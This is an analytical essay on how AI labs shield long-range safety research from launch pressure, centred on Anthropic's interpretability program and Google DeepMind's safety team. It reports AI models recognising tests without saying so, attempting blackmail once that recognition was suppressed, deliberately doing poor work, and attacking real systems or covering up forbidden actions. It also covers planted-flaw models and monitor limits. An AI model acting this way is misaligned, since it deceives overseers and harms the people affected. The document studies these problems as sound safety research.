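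Anthropic justified funding both as a "portfolio approach". Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, so the company described three scenarios and a use for its research in each.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing safety methods are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with misuse and social disruption |
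| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough work can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and warn the world |

Anthropic focused mainly on scenarios of intermediate difficulty, where it thought research would make the most difference. It expected to make progress in the easier ones by refining methods like Constitutional AI, and it thought mechanistic interpretability was the most promising approach for the harder ones.

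The portfolio also gives a lab a reason to keep funding exploratory work when every launch goes well. A pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because a deceptive model could behave well even on very hard tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab gives the optimistic scenario a 30 percent chance, the intermediate one 50 percent and the pessimistic one 20 percent. Its next model has a 90 percent chance of passing a demanding set of tests in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, and a 30 percent chance in the intermediate one. If the model passes, the chances of the three scenarios become 45, 25 and 30 percent. The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios are both more likely than before, and the odds between them are still 3 to 2.

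An interpretability method that examines a model's internals could distinguish a safe model from a deceptive one. If a safe model would pass such a check nine times in ten and a deceptive one three times in ten, a pass would raise the odds that the model is safe from 3:2 to 9:2. The case for funding this research is that nobody has a check with known error rates like these.

The portfolio is weak protection against a launch, though. It doesn't assign a share of staff or compute to any scenario, and Anthropic expected to "rapidly adjust" its allocation as it learned which scenario it was in. A manager could treat several launches without safety problems as evidence for the optimistic scenario and move people to release work while still following the approach. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest over the pessimistic scenario, since acting on it would mean urging the world to stop developing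 the kind of system the company sells.

Anthropic describes one occasion when it put research before a product. It says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It says it began deploying Claude once the gap between its model and the best public models had narrowed. The decision was easier than it would be now, because Anthropic had no Claude customers waiting for an upgrade.

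### Anthropic's present teams

Anthropic now lists five research teams: Alignment, Interpretability, Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research. The Alignment team studies the risks of AI models and how to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. The Frontier Red Team studies what the newest models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems.

The last three teams on that list belong to the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic set up to tell the public what it learns from building frontier systems. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute as head of public benefit, so the three teams have a senior sponsor whose title isn't about releasing models. The institute does not include Alignment and Interpretability, the teams that do most of the research on making future systems safe.

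Anthropic advertised for engineers to do "exploratory experimental research on AI safety", with a focus on powerful future systems. According to the advertisement, the Alignment Science team often works with Interpretability, the Frontier Red Team and Fine-Tuning, which trains models further after their initial training.

Several of these teams have a connection to launches. Interpretability researchers helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The Frontier Red Team studies subjects that overlap with the dangerous abilities labs must test for before a launch, so its members are natural candidates to do that testing. Societal Impacts works closely with the Safeguards team. Anthropic therefore seems to divide its researchers by subject rather than by how closely their work is tied to launches. An interpretability researcher can work on a five-year question one month and a system card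 the next, and short team descriptions don't show how often that happens.

### How Google DeepMind separated its researchers from Gemini

DeepMind once recruited for two subteams of its Technical AGI Safety group. The Alignment subteam studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment subteam studied how to make a capable system do what people want when people find it hard to say what that is. The two evolved into the present AGI Safety and Alignment Team. According to a Google DeepMind recruiting post, Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team in early 2025, and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was its executive sponsor.

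*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reported that the team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in total. In the discussion under it, a team member put the team's size at between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had about 16 people left in AGI safety in the month of that discussion.

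Dragan oversaw both the AGI team and Gemini Safety, which did safety training for the current Gemini models, so a launch manager could go to Gemini Safety first. The AGI team was not fully separate from release work, because one half, Frontier Safety, wrote Google's Frontier Safety Framework and tested new models for dangerous capabilities. The other half, AGI Alignment, did the longer-range research.

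A reader in the same discussion asked why the team didn't make practical defences its main work, since it had access to the models and their internals, and plenty of compute. The member replied that most of what a company must do to make a current product safe has little to do with misalignment. The member guessed that concentrating on this work would slow the team's research roughly tenfold, but thought some of it was worthwhile for the feedback and experience.

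Shah wrote in the recruiting post that researchers on the team could choose their own projects if they convinced him that the work could plausibly help and found enough collaborators. Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often. Shah guessed that his own views determined about half of the team's priorities.

Some projects tested whether an area deserved a long-term program. In one, researchers studied grokking, in which a neural network gets much better at new examples long after it has learned its training examples almost perfectly. Their explanation correctly predicted several new effects, but the work mostly didn't produce the safety benefit they had hoped for, so the team stopped investing in that area.

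Shah said that compute wasn't holding back any current project. He estimated that increasing staff by any percentage up to about 25 would help ten times as much as increasing compute by the same percentage. Superalignment's members, by contrast, said that a lack of compute held back their work. Shah was recruiting, so he had a reason to describe the situation favorably, but he also conceded that more pressing matters take priority over AGI safety at least to some degree.

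### The move towards Gemini

The team has since become less separate from Gemini product work. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team used to avoid Gemini's current priorities because working on them took a lot of effort and they seemed a poor guide to future risks. A new area, Deep Alignment, now works closely with Gemini teams to get safety improvements into the product.

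They give three reasons. First, they expect important future systems to resemble current models, so progress on current models should carry over. Neel Nanda's interpretability group, which is part of the team and took a pragmatic turn earlier, expects the same. Second, choices made now, such as having models reason in readable language, may shape later models. Third, if AI progress is fast, a near-future Gemini model may be doing the research, so the team needs to align that model.

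Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that Google has to produce one set of model weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, languages, following instructions and safety. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage another, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. He said his team increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" rather than look for the ideal method and write a paper. A separate team can invent a method on its own but needs the people who build Gemini to put it into the model.

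Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, admit that the team's focus on future systems has probably made it late to some opportunities with present ones. They expect the team to put a growing fraction of its effort into implementation, but plan to keep investing in research on aligning very powerful AI so as not to "lose sight of that goal". They don't say how large either share will be.

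The research on amplified oversight is a good example of what remains. It studies how a weak overseer can train a stronger system. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. A dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard pieces, one of them false, and the honest opponent may be unable to find the false one. In the team's newer version, the opponent instead estimates how likely each piece is to be true. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is wrong, but its own confusing argument prevents it from doing so. Another group has proved that any generally competent agent must learn a model of its world. A Gemini launch seems unlikely to depend on either result.

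The recruiting post of early 2025 also allows a rough check on the team's progress, because it listed six goals for the end of that year. By July 2026 the team had published a general safety plan, research on when a model's written reasoning can be trusted, and tests of whether models can act stealthily. It had also helped deploy detectors that use Gemini's internal activity to catch misuse. These results appear to match four of the goals. A fifth was to show debate beating strong alternatives on a realistic task. The oversight group now spends most of its effort on experiments with debate, but it hasn't published them. This may only mean that the hardest research takes longest, but a team under pressure to improve Gemini would also find this work the easiest to delay.

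In the same interview, Shah argued against asking companies for firm safety commitments, because the best course of action keeps changing. A few years ago, many people wanted to train models on alignment research so that the models could help with it. Opinion has since nearly reversed, because the same text might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or evade the safeguards it describes.

This is a convincing objection to promising a particular method, but a much weaker one to promising resources, because a team with guaranteed staff for three years could have changed its mind about training data just as easily. The Howard Hughes institute's long appointments worked this way.

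### Google's reorganization in 2026

The team lost a sympathetic chief executive in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis gave up the post at Google DeepMind to become its chairman (Nolan 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Shah had told Wiblin that Hassabis founded DeepMind with safety as part of its mission. Koray Kavukcuoglu, formerly the chief technology officer, now runs the lab (ITPro, *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*). He may value safety just as much, but he took over amid worries that Google was falling behind, so he has a strong reason to prioritize the next model.

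Later that month, news broke that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organization. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move brings them closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described worries that the staff would lose independence, access and the ability to detect threats. Google had done the reverse in 2024, when its *Building for our AI future* announced that its Responsible AI researchers would move into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built".

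The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. That is closer to release work than to Shah's research, so the move does not in itself reduce exploratory work, but it could do so indirectly. If people in global affairs find it harder to get access to unreleased models, someone inside DeepMind will have to do more of the testing, and this could fall to the AGI safety team because it has the right skills.

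### Meta's fundamental research laboratory

FAIR, the fundamental AI research laboratory Meta founded in 2013, did open-ended research on AI in general and had no charter for long-range safety research like Superalignment's. The work of Meta's Responsible AI team was closer to safety, but the company broke up the team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products.

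In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI work into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. FAIR became one part of it, alongside groups for products, infrastructure and the most capable models. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs across the organization, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group building the most capable models. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced the following month that he was leaving to start a company.

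Meta's cuts to FAIR are therefore evidence about exploratory research in general. FAIR had its own identity, a famous founder and twelve years of published work, but Meta still cut its staff while protecting the team responsible for its next model. A safety group with the same standing at Meta would have had little reason to expect better treatment.

### Safe Superintelligence, a company without a launch

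Ilya Sutskever tried to stop release work from competing with safety research by founding a company that planned no interim releases. He started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after leaving OpenAI in May 2024. They said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then, so that short-term commercial pressure wouldn't affect its work.

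Investors accepted these terms and valued the company at about $32 billion in April 2025. Gross left a few months later, and Sutskever became chief executive. By the end of that year, the company had released no product or substantial research. Outsiders couldn't tell whether working without deadlines had produced better safety research, or even how much of the work concerned safety, since the planned product is also an extremely capable AI system.

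The promise also depends on the people who made it. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, partly because it could take a long time and partly because the public benefits from seeing powerful AI in use. Both reasons are sensible, but if the company releases products along the way, it will have launch dates like other labs. Until then, its researchers depend on investors' patience, which could run out without warning, rather than on customers' demands.

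### Sponsors, separation and evidence of survival

| Group | Senior sponsor | Separation from launches | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AGI safety team | Shane Legg, as of early 2025 | Mostly separate in 2024, closer to Gemini by 2026 | Since 2016, by its own account |
| Anthropic's Alignment Science team | Company leadership, through the portfolio approach | Works with model-training and testing teams | Visible mainly through publications |
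| FAIR at Meta | Yann LeCun, until late 2025 | Separate laboratory, inside a larger AI organization from 2025 | Since 2013, with cuts in 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, as chief executive | Complete while it has no product | Since June 2024 |

Google DeepMind's team is the best example of a long-range safety group surviving inside a company with products. It has lasted through a change of name and several changes of structure. In 2024 it had four leaders and a sponsor, so one resignation was less likely to end it than at OpenAI. Debate, interpretability and the causal study of agents appear in the team's accounts of both 2024 and 2026, which is some evidence that the research continued. But the same people wrote both accounts, and neither gives a budget.

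The evidence that Anthropic's Alignment Science team has persisted comes almost entirely from its publications. In May 2026, Anthropic's website listed 51 posts by the Alignment team, 38 by the Frontier Red Team and 35 by Interpretability. New work was still appearing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* that July. One of the new studies looked at how to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that a developer can switch off. Another, from June, developed a way to test defences against AI systems that deliberately do poor work on alignment research. Both look like exploratory research, and they show that some people at Anthropic had time for it.

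The number of posts is a poor measure of how much time a team spends on research. Papers appear months after the experiments, so a team that lost half its staff in spring could still publish steadily through the summer. The Superalignment team published research while its members were complaining that they had too little compute. Counting posts can also understate a team's work. It would do so for the debate experiments at Google DeepMind, which take up most of one group's effort and have so far produced no paper.

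## Anthropic's mechanistic interpretability program since 2021

Anthropic's interpretability program began before Claude existed, and its main ideas came from work done before the company was founded. Chris Olah, the co-founder who started the program, had spent four years at Google Brain building tools that show what the parts of a neural network respond to. He then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020. In 2021, he described what he had learned and what worried him in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

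A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, joined by adjustable numbers called parameters. Olah and his colleagues studied networks that classify images and found neurons that respond to recognisable things, such as wheels. They could sometimes trace how a group of connected neurons works together, and they called such a group a circuit. For example, a neuron that detects cars responds to wheels below the body of a car. They understood some circuits well enough to write the parameters by hand, and they found the same circuits in networks with different designs and training data.

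The main worry was the size of the models. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah was optimistic about closing this gap, but he also had fallback goals that could still be useful if researchers couldn't understand a whole system. They might understand one aspect of it, such as whether it was manipulating someone at that moment. If even that was too hard, they might catch problems some of the time, which would give developers a chance to start over and give everyone else some idea of how common the problems were.

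In 2023, Anthropic called interpretability a "big, risky bet" but saw some hope because its team had explained parts of small language models, including a mechanism behind much of the models' ability to pick up a pattern from a prompt. The company set no budget or deadline for the research.

### Superposition with two neurons

Language models turned out to be harder to interpret than image classifiers. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that the team soon found some neurons that stood for a single word or idea, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture. This is caused by superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

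An invented network with two neurons and three concepts shows how this works.

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Debt | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph with one axis for each neuron, the three concepts are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. A researcher who watches only neuron 1 sees it react to rain, tennis and debt, and can't tell what it represents. The rest of the network can still distinguish the concepts. To check for rain, it multiplies each neuron's value by the corresponding number in the rain row and adds the results. A text about rain alone scores 1 for rain and −0.5 for each of the others. If the network treats negative scores as zero, only the score for rain remains, which is correct.

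If the text is about both rain and tennis, the neurons' values add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The scores are 0.5 for rain, 0.5 for tennis and −1 for debt, so the network detects the right concepts but at half strength. If all three concepts occur, the values cancel out and the network detects nothing.

Superposition therefore works well only when concepts seldom occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 1 percent of texts, only about one in a hundred texts that mention any of them will mention more than one. The network makes a few errors but can represent a third concept. The gain is far larger in real models, which represent millions of concepts with tens of thousands of neurons, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a critical history from September 2026.

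### How a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts

To undo superposition, researchers need the table of concepts, but they have only the neurons' values. They train a sparse autoencoder to estimate the table from many examples of those values. Anthropic's team borrowed the method from signal processing, as other researchers were doing at about the same time.

The neurons' values at one moment are called an activation. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation, x, as a weighted sum of learned directions, d, using weights, w, that can't be negative:

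rebuilt x = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

There are usually many more directions than neurons. Training adjusts the directions, and the small network that chooses the weights, to make the following loss as low as possible:

loss = (distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the weights, scaled by λ, which researchers choose.

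The rain example shows why the penalty is necessary. Weights of 1 for rain and 0 for tennis and debt rebuild the activation perfectly. But the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of each changes nothing, and weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 rebuild it just as well. Reconstruction error alone can't tell these answers apart. The weights add up to 1 in the first answer and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the simpler and correct one. (It also makes the weights slightly too small. If λ is 0.2, the best weight for rain is 0.9.)

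The penalty can also lead to a wrong answer. A text about rain and tennis needs a weight of 1 for each, or 2 in total. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth direction, it can learn one for the combination and rebuild the activation with a single weight of 1. This lowers the loss but gives the researchers a "rain and tennis" concept that the network may not use. The results therefore depend partly on how many directions the researchers allow. This may partly explain why, as Astral Codex Ten reports, different teams mapping the same model got different results.

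### From a one-layer model to circuits

The team published its first paper on language models in December 2021. Olah recalled in the July 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that, at the time of that paper, the team could not yet extract features, its name for the concepts an autoencoder finds. It spent much of 2022 on other approaches, including a study of superposition in networks small enough to understand completely.

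The first large result from a sparse autoencoder came in October 2023, 22 months after the program's first paper. The team extracted many interpretable features, including one that responded to text about God, from a model with only 512 neurons and a single layer, or stage of processing.

In May 2024 the team applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and found over 30 million features. One responded to hedging or hesitation, and another to genres of music that express discontent. There were too many features to label by hand, so the team had an AI system describe them. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and 30 million would be at most 3 percent of that.

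The team also showed that features affect a model's behaviour. It strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and put the altered model online for 24 hours. The model brought up the bridge in response to almost any query, according to *Unlocking AI understanding*, an Anthropic brochure for business customers.

A feature shows that a concept is present, but not how the model uses it. In March 2025, two papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku traced connections between features. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Willison noted in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the model also plans rhymes in advance and handles the same prompt in three languages with similar circuits. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the tracing tools, outside groups were still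 extending them a year later.

Researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. He conceded that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". After four years, the program's science had improved greatly, but it had not yet produced a dependable safety test.

### The papers of 2026

The main papers of 2026 relied less on splitting activations into millions of parts. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the list of weights with ordinary text. The researchers trained one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewarded both copies when the rebuilt activation was close to the original.

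This training doesn't require the description to be true or readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. In the tests, however, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models studied. For example, they could reveal a user's occupation when the model could infer it from context. The researchers also checked their case studies with other methods, which matters because a fluent explanation is easy to believe even when it is wrong.

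In July, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It shows which words an activation is likely to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers calculate how a small change to an activation in one layer would affect the final layer, at the same point in the text and at every later point. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix, J, for each layer. For an activation h, the lens then calculates:

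word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here, norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts is essential because a change might affect the next word for reasons peculiar to one prompt. The average shows which words the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce.

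The lens reveals a small, changing set of words that often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in this set, the model changed its answer about the number of legs from eight to six. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together, according to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*. When the researchers suppressed the whole set of representations, the model still wrote fluently but could no longer reason in several steps. In one test it continued a Spanish passage in good Spanish while calling the language French.

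Gurnee and colleagues compared this to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its processing unconsciously and makes a small part available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collected responses from invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the two discussed the work with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey over several rounds, and Gurnee and colleagues revised their paper partly in response. Dehaene and Naccache were well placed to find mistakes in the comparison, though they also have an interest in seeing their theory apply more widely. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example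 on an open model, which is a more independent check of the method but not of the results on Claude.

In its basic form, the lens misses concepts that the model can't express in a single token (a word or piece of a word), and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

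### What kept the program going

The founders' support is the only likely reason for the program's survival that has direct testimony behind it. Amodei wrote that when he and Olah left to start Anthropic, the company's founders decided to make interpretability a central part of its direction. Olah, a co-founder, led the program's research, and Amodei, the chief executive, argued for it in public. A co-founder, Sutskever, also led OpenAI's Superalignment team, so a co-founder's leadership can't be enough on its own to sustain a program. But Sutskever had fallen out with his chief executive, and there is no sign that Olah did.

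Interpretability also has its own team, which Anthropic's *Research* page still listed separately from Alignment in December 2026. This separation may have protected its researchers from launches, but that is an inference. Anthropic has not published the team's headcount, and the estimate of about 50 people that sometimes circulates has no source. The page's count of the team's posts is also unreliable, since it was 35 in both May and December even though Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models* (2026) under interpretability in between.

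The team created its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, to publish interactive articles. It would have sent them to Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped to found, but Distill was on hiatus. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* gives that as the reason for the site and does not mention protection from product deadlines. The site probably still helped the program, because the team could publish without waiting for a conference and outsiders would have noticed if it had stopped publishing.

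The site also carries small updates, which the team asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some are results that the researchers never expect to turn into a paper. These updates plausibly made exploration easier, because researchers could share a few weeks' work even when it led nowhere. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic copy of the site's news feed, lists two collections of updates in 2023, eight in 2024 and seven in 2025. The team still described the collections as monthly in the September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) but dropped the word in October. The feed lists no collection between 26 November 2025 and 1 June 2026, although longer papers continued to appear.

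The commercial argument probably came too late to explain the early years. In 2025 Amodei said Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations. Mortgage lending is one example, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. In the brochure, Anthropic offers businesses better control over models, improved safety and help with regulation, but admits that the techniques need much more work to be practical. The brochure is undated, but it describes research on Claude 3 Sonnet, so Anthropic can't have written it before 2024. Neither document gives an example of a customer using interpretability this way.

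The program's modest computing needs may have mattered more. Amodei says many parts of the field don't need huge computational resources, and the team's early experiments used very small networks, so they would have taken few processors away from Claude. The team also had new results every year, so Anthropic didn't have to wait until 2025 to see whether it was learning anything. Both explanations are inferences, but they fit the record better than the commercial one.

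### From a planted flaw to release testing

Anthropic first tried the tools on a deliberately flawed model. One group gave the model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other groups had to find it. According to Amodei, multiple groups succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. The experiment was a fair test of the investigators because the first group knew the answer, but it was a less certain guide to real flaws, which may be subtler or mixed up with others.

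The team then studied models that Anthropic was about to release. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested, and misaligned behaviour reappeared.

The July 2026 paper supports this finding with a different method. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail a supervisor, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed those representations, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Two methods now suggest that part of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, so it is less likely that either result was an artefact of the method used.

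Anthropic also used the autoencoders that describe activations in words when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In a similar blackmail test, the model refused on ethical grounds and never wrote that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that this unwritten recognition exceeded 5 percent in ten of 16 evaluations, while written recognition stayed near zero in most. A good score and innocent-looking reasoning may therefore both overstate how well a model will behave with real users after launch.

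These tools also help find flaws that researchers have planted in models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the text autoencoders to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better with them than with other tools, and could sometimes succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave. In another deliberately misaligned model, trained to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick".

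Anthropic first relied on the text autoencoders in its audit of Opus 4.6, before outsiders could examine them. It published the method on 7 May, three months after the model's launch. A release schedule makes this order likely, because the audit has to be ready before the launch, while the paper can come later.

### The team's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team's main focus used to be a long-term program to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into parts. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues some basic research on how models reason and generalise.

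Lindsey's first reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability for its current safety work. Researchers want to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and predict how training will affect future models.

His second reason is that people may soon learn less from reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, safety staff will need ways to inspect activations directly.

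The third reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey says the team has recently "invested significantly" in finding out why these incidents happened. Investigators often need to know what was happening inside a model when it acted, and the interpretability team is the obvious group to ask.

Lindsey presents the change as the team's own response to urgent problems, and his reasons are good. He doesn't say that a launch manager took his colleagues or that executives refused them compute. But he is writing on his employer's website, and he gives no numbers for the staff or time involved. The loss to exploratory research is therefore hard to measure, though the new time horizon gives some idea of it.

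An 18-month limit starting from the team's first paper in December 2021 would have expired in June 2023, more than three months before the first large result from a sparse autoencoder and more than two years before the audit of Sonnet 4.5. A manager who strictly applied today's limit in 2021 would probably have rejected the program.

The case for quick results is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2021, because the team now has several tools to apply to commercial models, up from none, and those models need checking. But people will be able to make the same argument after the next incident and the next launch. If the team accepts the argument every time, it will keep postponing the long-term work without anyone deciding to end it.

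Of the three collections of small updates known from June to October 2026, two came from Anthropic's program for external fellows: the improved lens, and work on sparse autoencoders by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*. The third, by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, looked at which features can steer a model's behaviour. This also hints that fellows may be taking over some of the refinement of research tools while employees work on audits and incidents, though three collections are too few to be sure.

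The shift also matters outside Anthropic. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the Google DeepMind team's turn to a more pragmatic approach, after which Anthropic was the most obvious place for more ambitious research. Anthropic's team has now moved toward the pragmatic approach too.

### Amodei's targets for 2027 and after

In his 2025 essay, Amodei set a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He compared this to an MRI scan and expected it to become a key part of testing the most capable models.

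He chose the nearer date because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If "by 2027" means the start of the year, Anthropic had less than a month left when Lindsey published his update. The published evidence falls well short of the goal. Interpretability has revealed some important problems that other tests missed, especially cases where a model recognized a test without saying so. But Anthropic has published no estimate of the share of problems its tools catch, so there is no basis for saying they catch "most" of them. Lindsey also lists improving, evaluating and deploying these methods as urgent tasks, which suggests that they aren't yet reliable.

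The incidents also suggest that interpretability tools were not reliably detecting problems. Lindsey describes the team's work on the incidents as forensic, meaning that researchers explained the behaviour after it had happened. The tools may have failed to detect it, or nobody may have been running them at the time, in which case they couldn't have detected it.

Serious misbehaviour is also hard to detect reliably because it is rare. Suppose a hypothetical monitor catches 90 percent of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is bad, a million conversations contain 100 bad ones. The monitor catches 90 of them but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are real. Safety staff could still use it to choose conversations for a closer look, but they couldn't shut down a model every time the monitor raised an alert.

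Anthropic could still succeed if "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and the team's new priorities should help. A convincing test would include many models with different hidden flaws and some without, and would count both the flaws found and the false alarms. Anthropic has already run smaller experiments of this kind.

It is too early to judge the longer forecast, but its basis has changed. Amodei drew much of his confidence from the progress on circuits, and the team no longer puts most of its effort into breaking models down completely. A useful scan may not require a complete breakdown, just as doctors can find a tumour without understanding the whole brain. Olah's fallback plans from 2021 also allowed for catching problems only some of the time.

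### The case against the bet

Astral Codex Ten gives a harsh account of sparse autoencoders after the excitement of 2023. Methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones. Features that looked precise turned out to be vague. For example, one that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. On practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team had reached a similar conclusion from its own experiments.

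A critic can reasonably ask why Anthropic spent years trying to break models down into features if its most useful tools didn't depend on finishing that work. The best-known safety result from the program, the Sonnet 4.5 audit, relied on a simple subtraction that sparse autoencoders did not improve on. The Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens, an older and simpler technique that also reads words from a model's activations.

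Anthropic has responded only indirectly, in several documents. In 2023 it promised to change direction if the evidence favoured other work, and Lindsey says the team has now done so. Amodei argues that partial progress in interpretability is useful because each advance makes problems somewhat easier to find. Lindsey adds that models are putting less of their reasoning into words, so a lab that can read only their output may miss more and more.

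These answers are good reasons to have an interpretability team, but weaker reasons to pursue the original plan of understanding models completely. However, the lens and the written descriptions, like sparse autoencoders, can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, which auditors need when they don't know what the flaw is.

The program also gave Anthropic experienced people and working software before it needed them for an audit. A lab couldn't have hired and trained such a group in the few weeks before a launch. A lab might have built a similar group, perhaps at lower cost, by looking for simple, practical tools from the start, but no lab tried that approach alongside Anthropic's for comparison.

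## External fellows programs

While Anthropic's interpretability team turned to audits and incidents in 2026, external fellows produced some of its published work on research tools. Fellows don't work for the company, so a launch manager can't assign them to a release, but they depend on mentors who are employees.

### From application to paper

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and the first cohort started in March 2025. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows had taken part by autumn 2026.

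Selection mostly tests whether someone can carry out a project. Applicants for the October 2025 cohort took a 90-minute Python test while Anthropic collected references. The later stages were a 55-minute coding interview with no machine learning, a 15-minute conversation about research ideas with a team leader from Alignment Science, and a five-hour take-home research project. Applicants don't need a doctorate or experience in the field.

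Mentors then pitch ideas to the new fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. The subjects include scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), AI security, interpretability, the welfare of AI models, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Fellows have a real choice of project, but an employee proposes the ideas, and the work has to fit Anthropic's research priorities.

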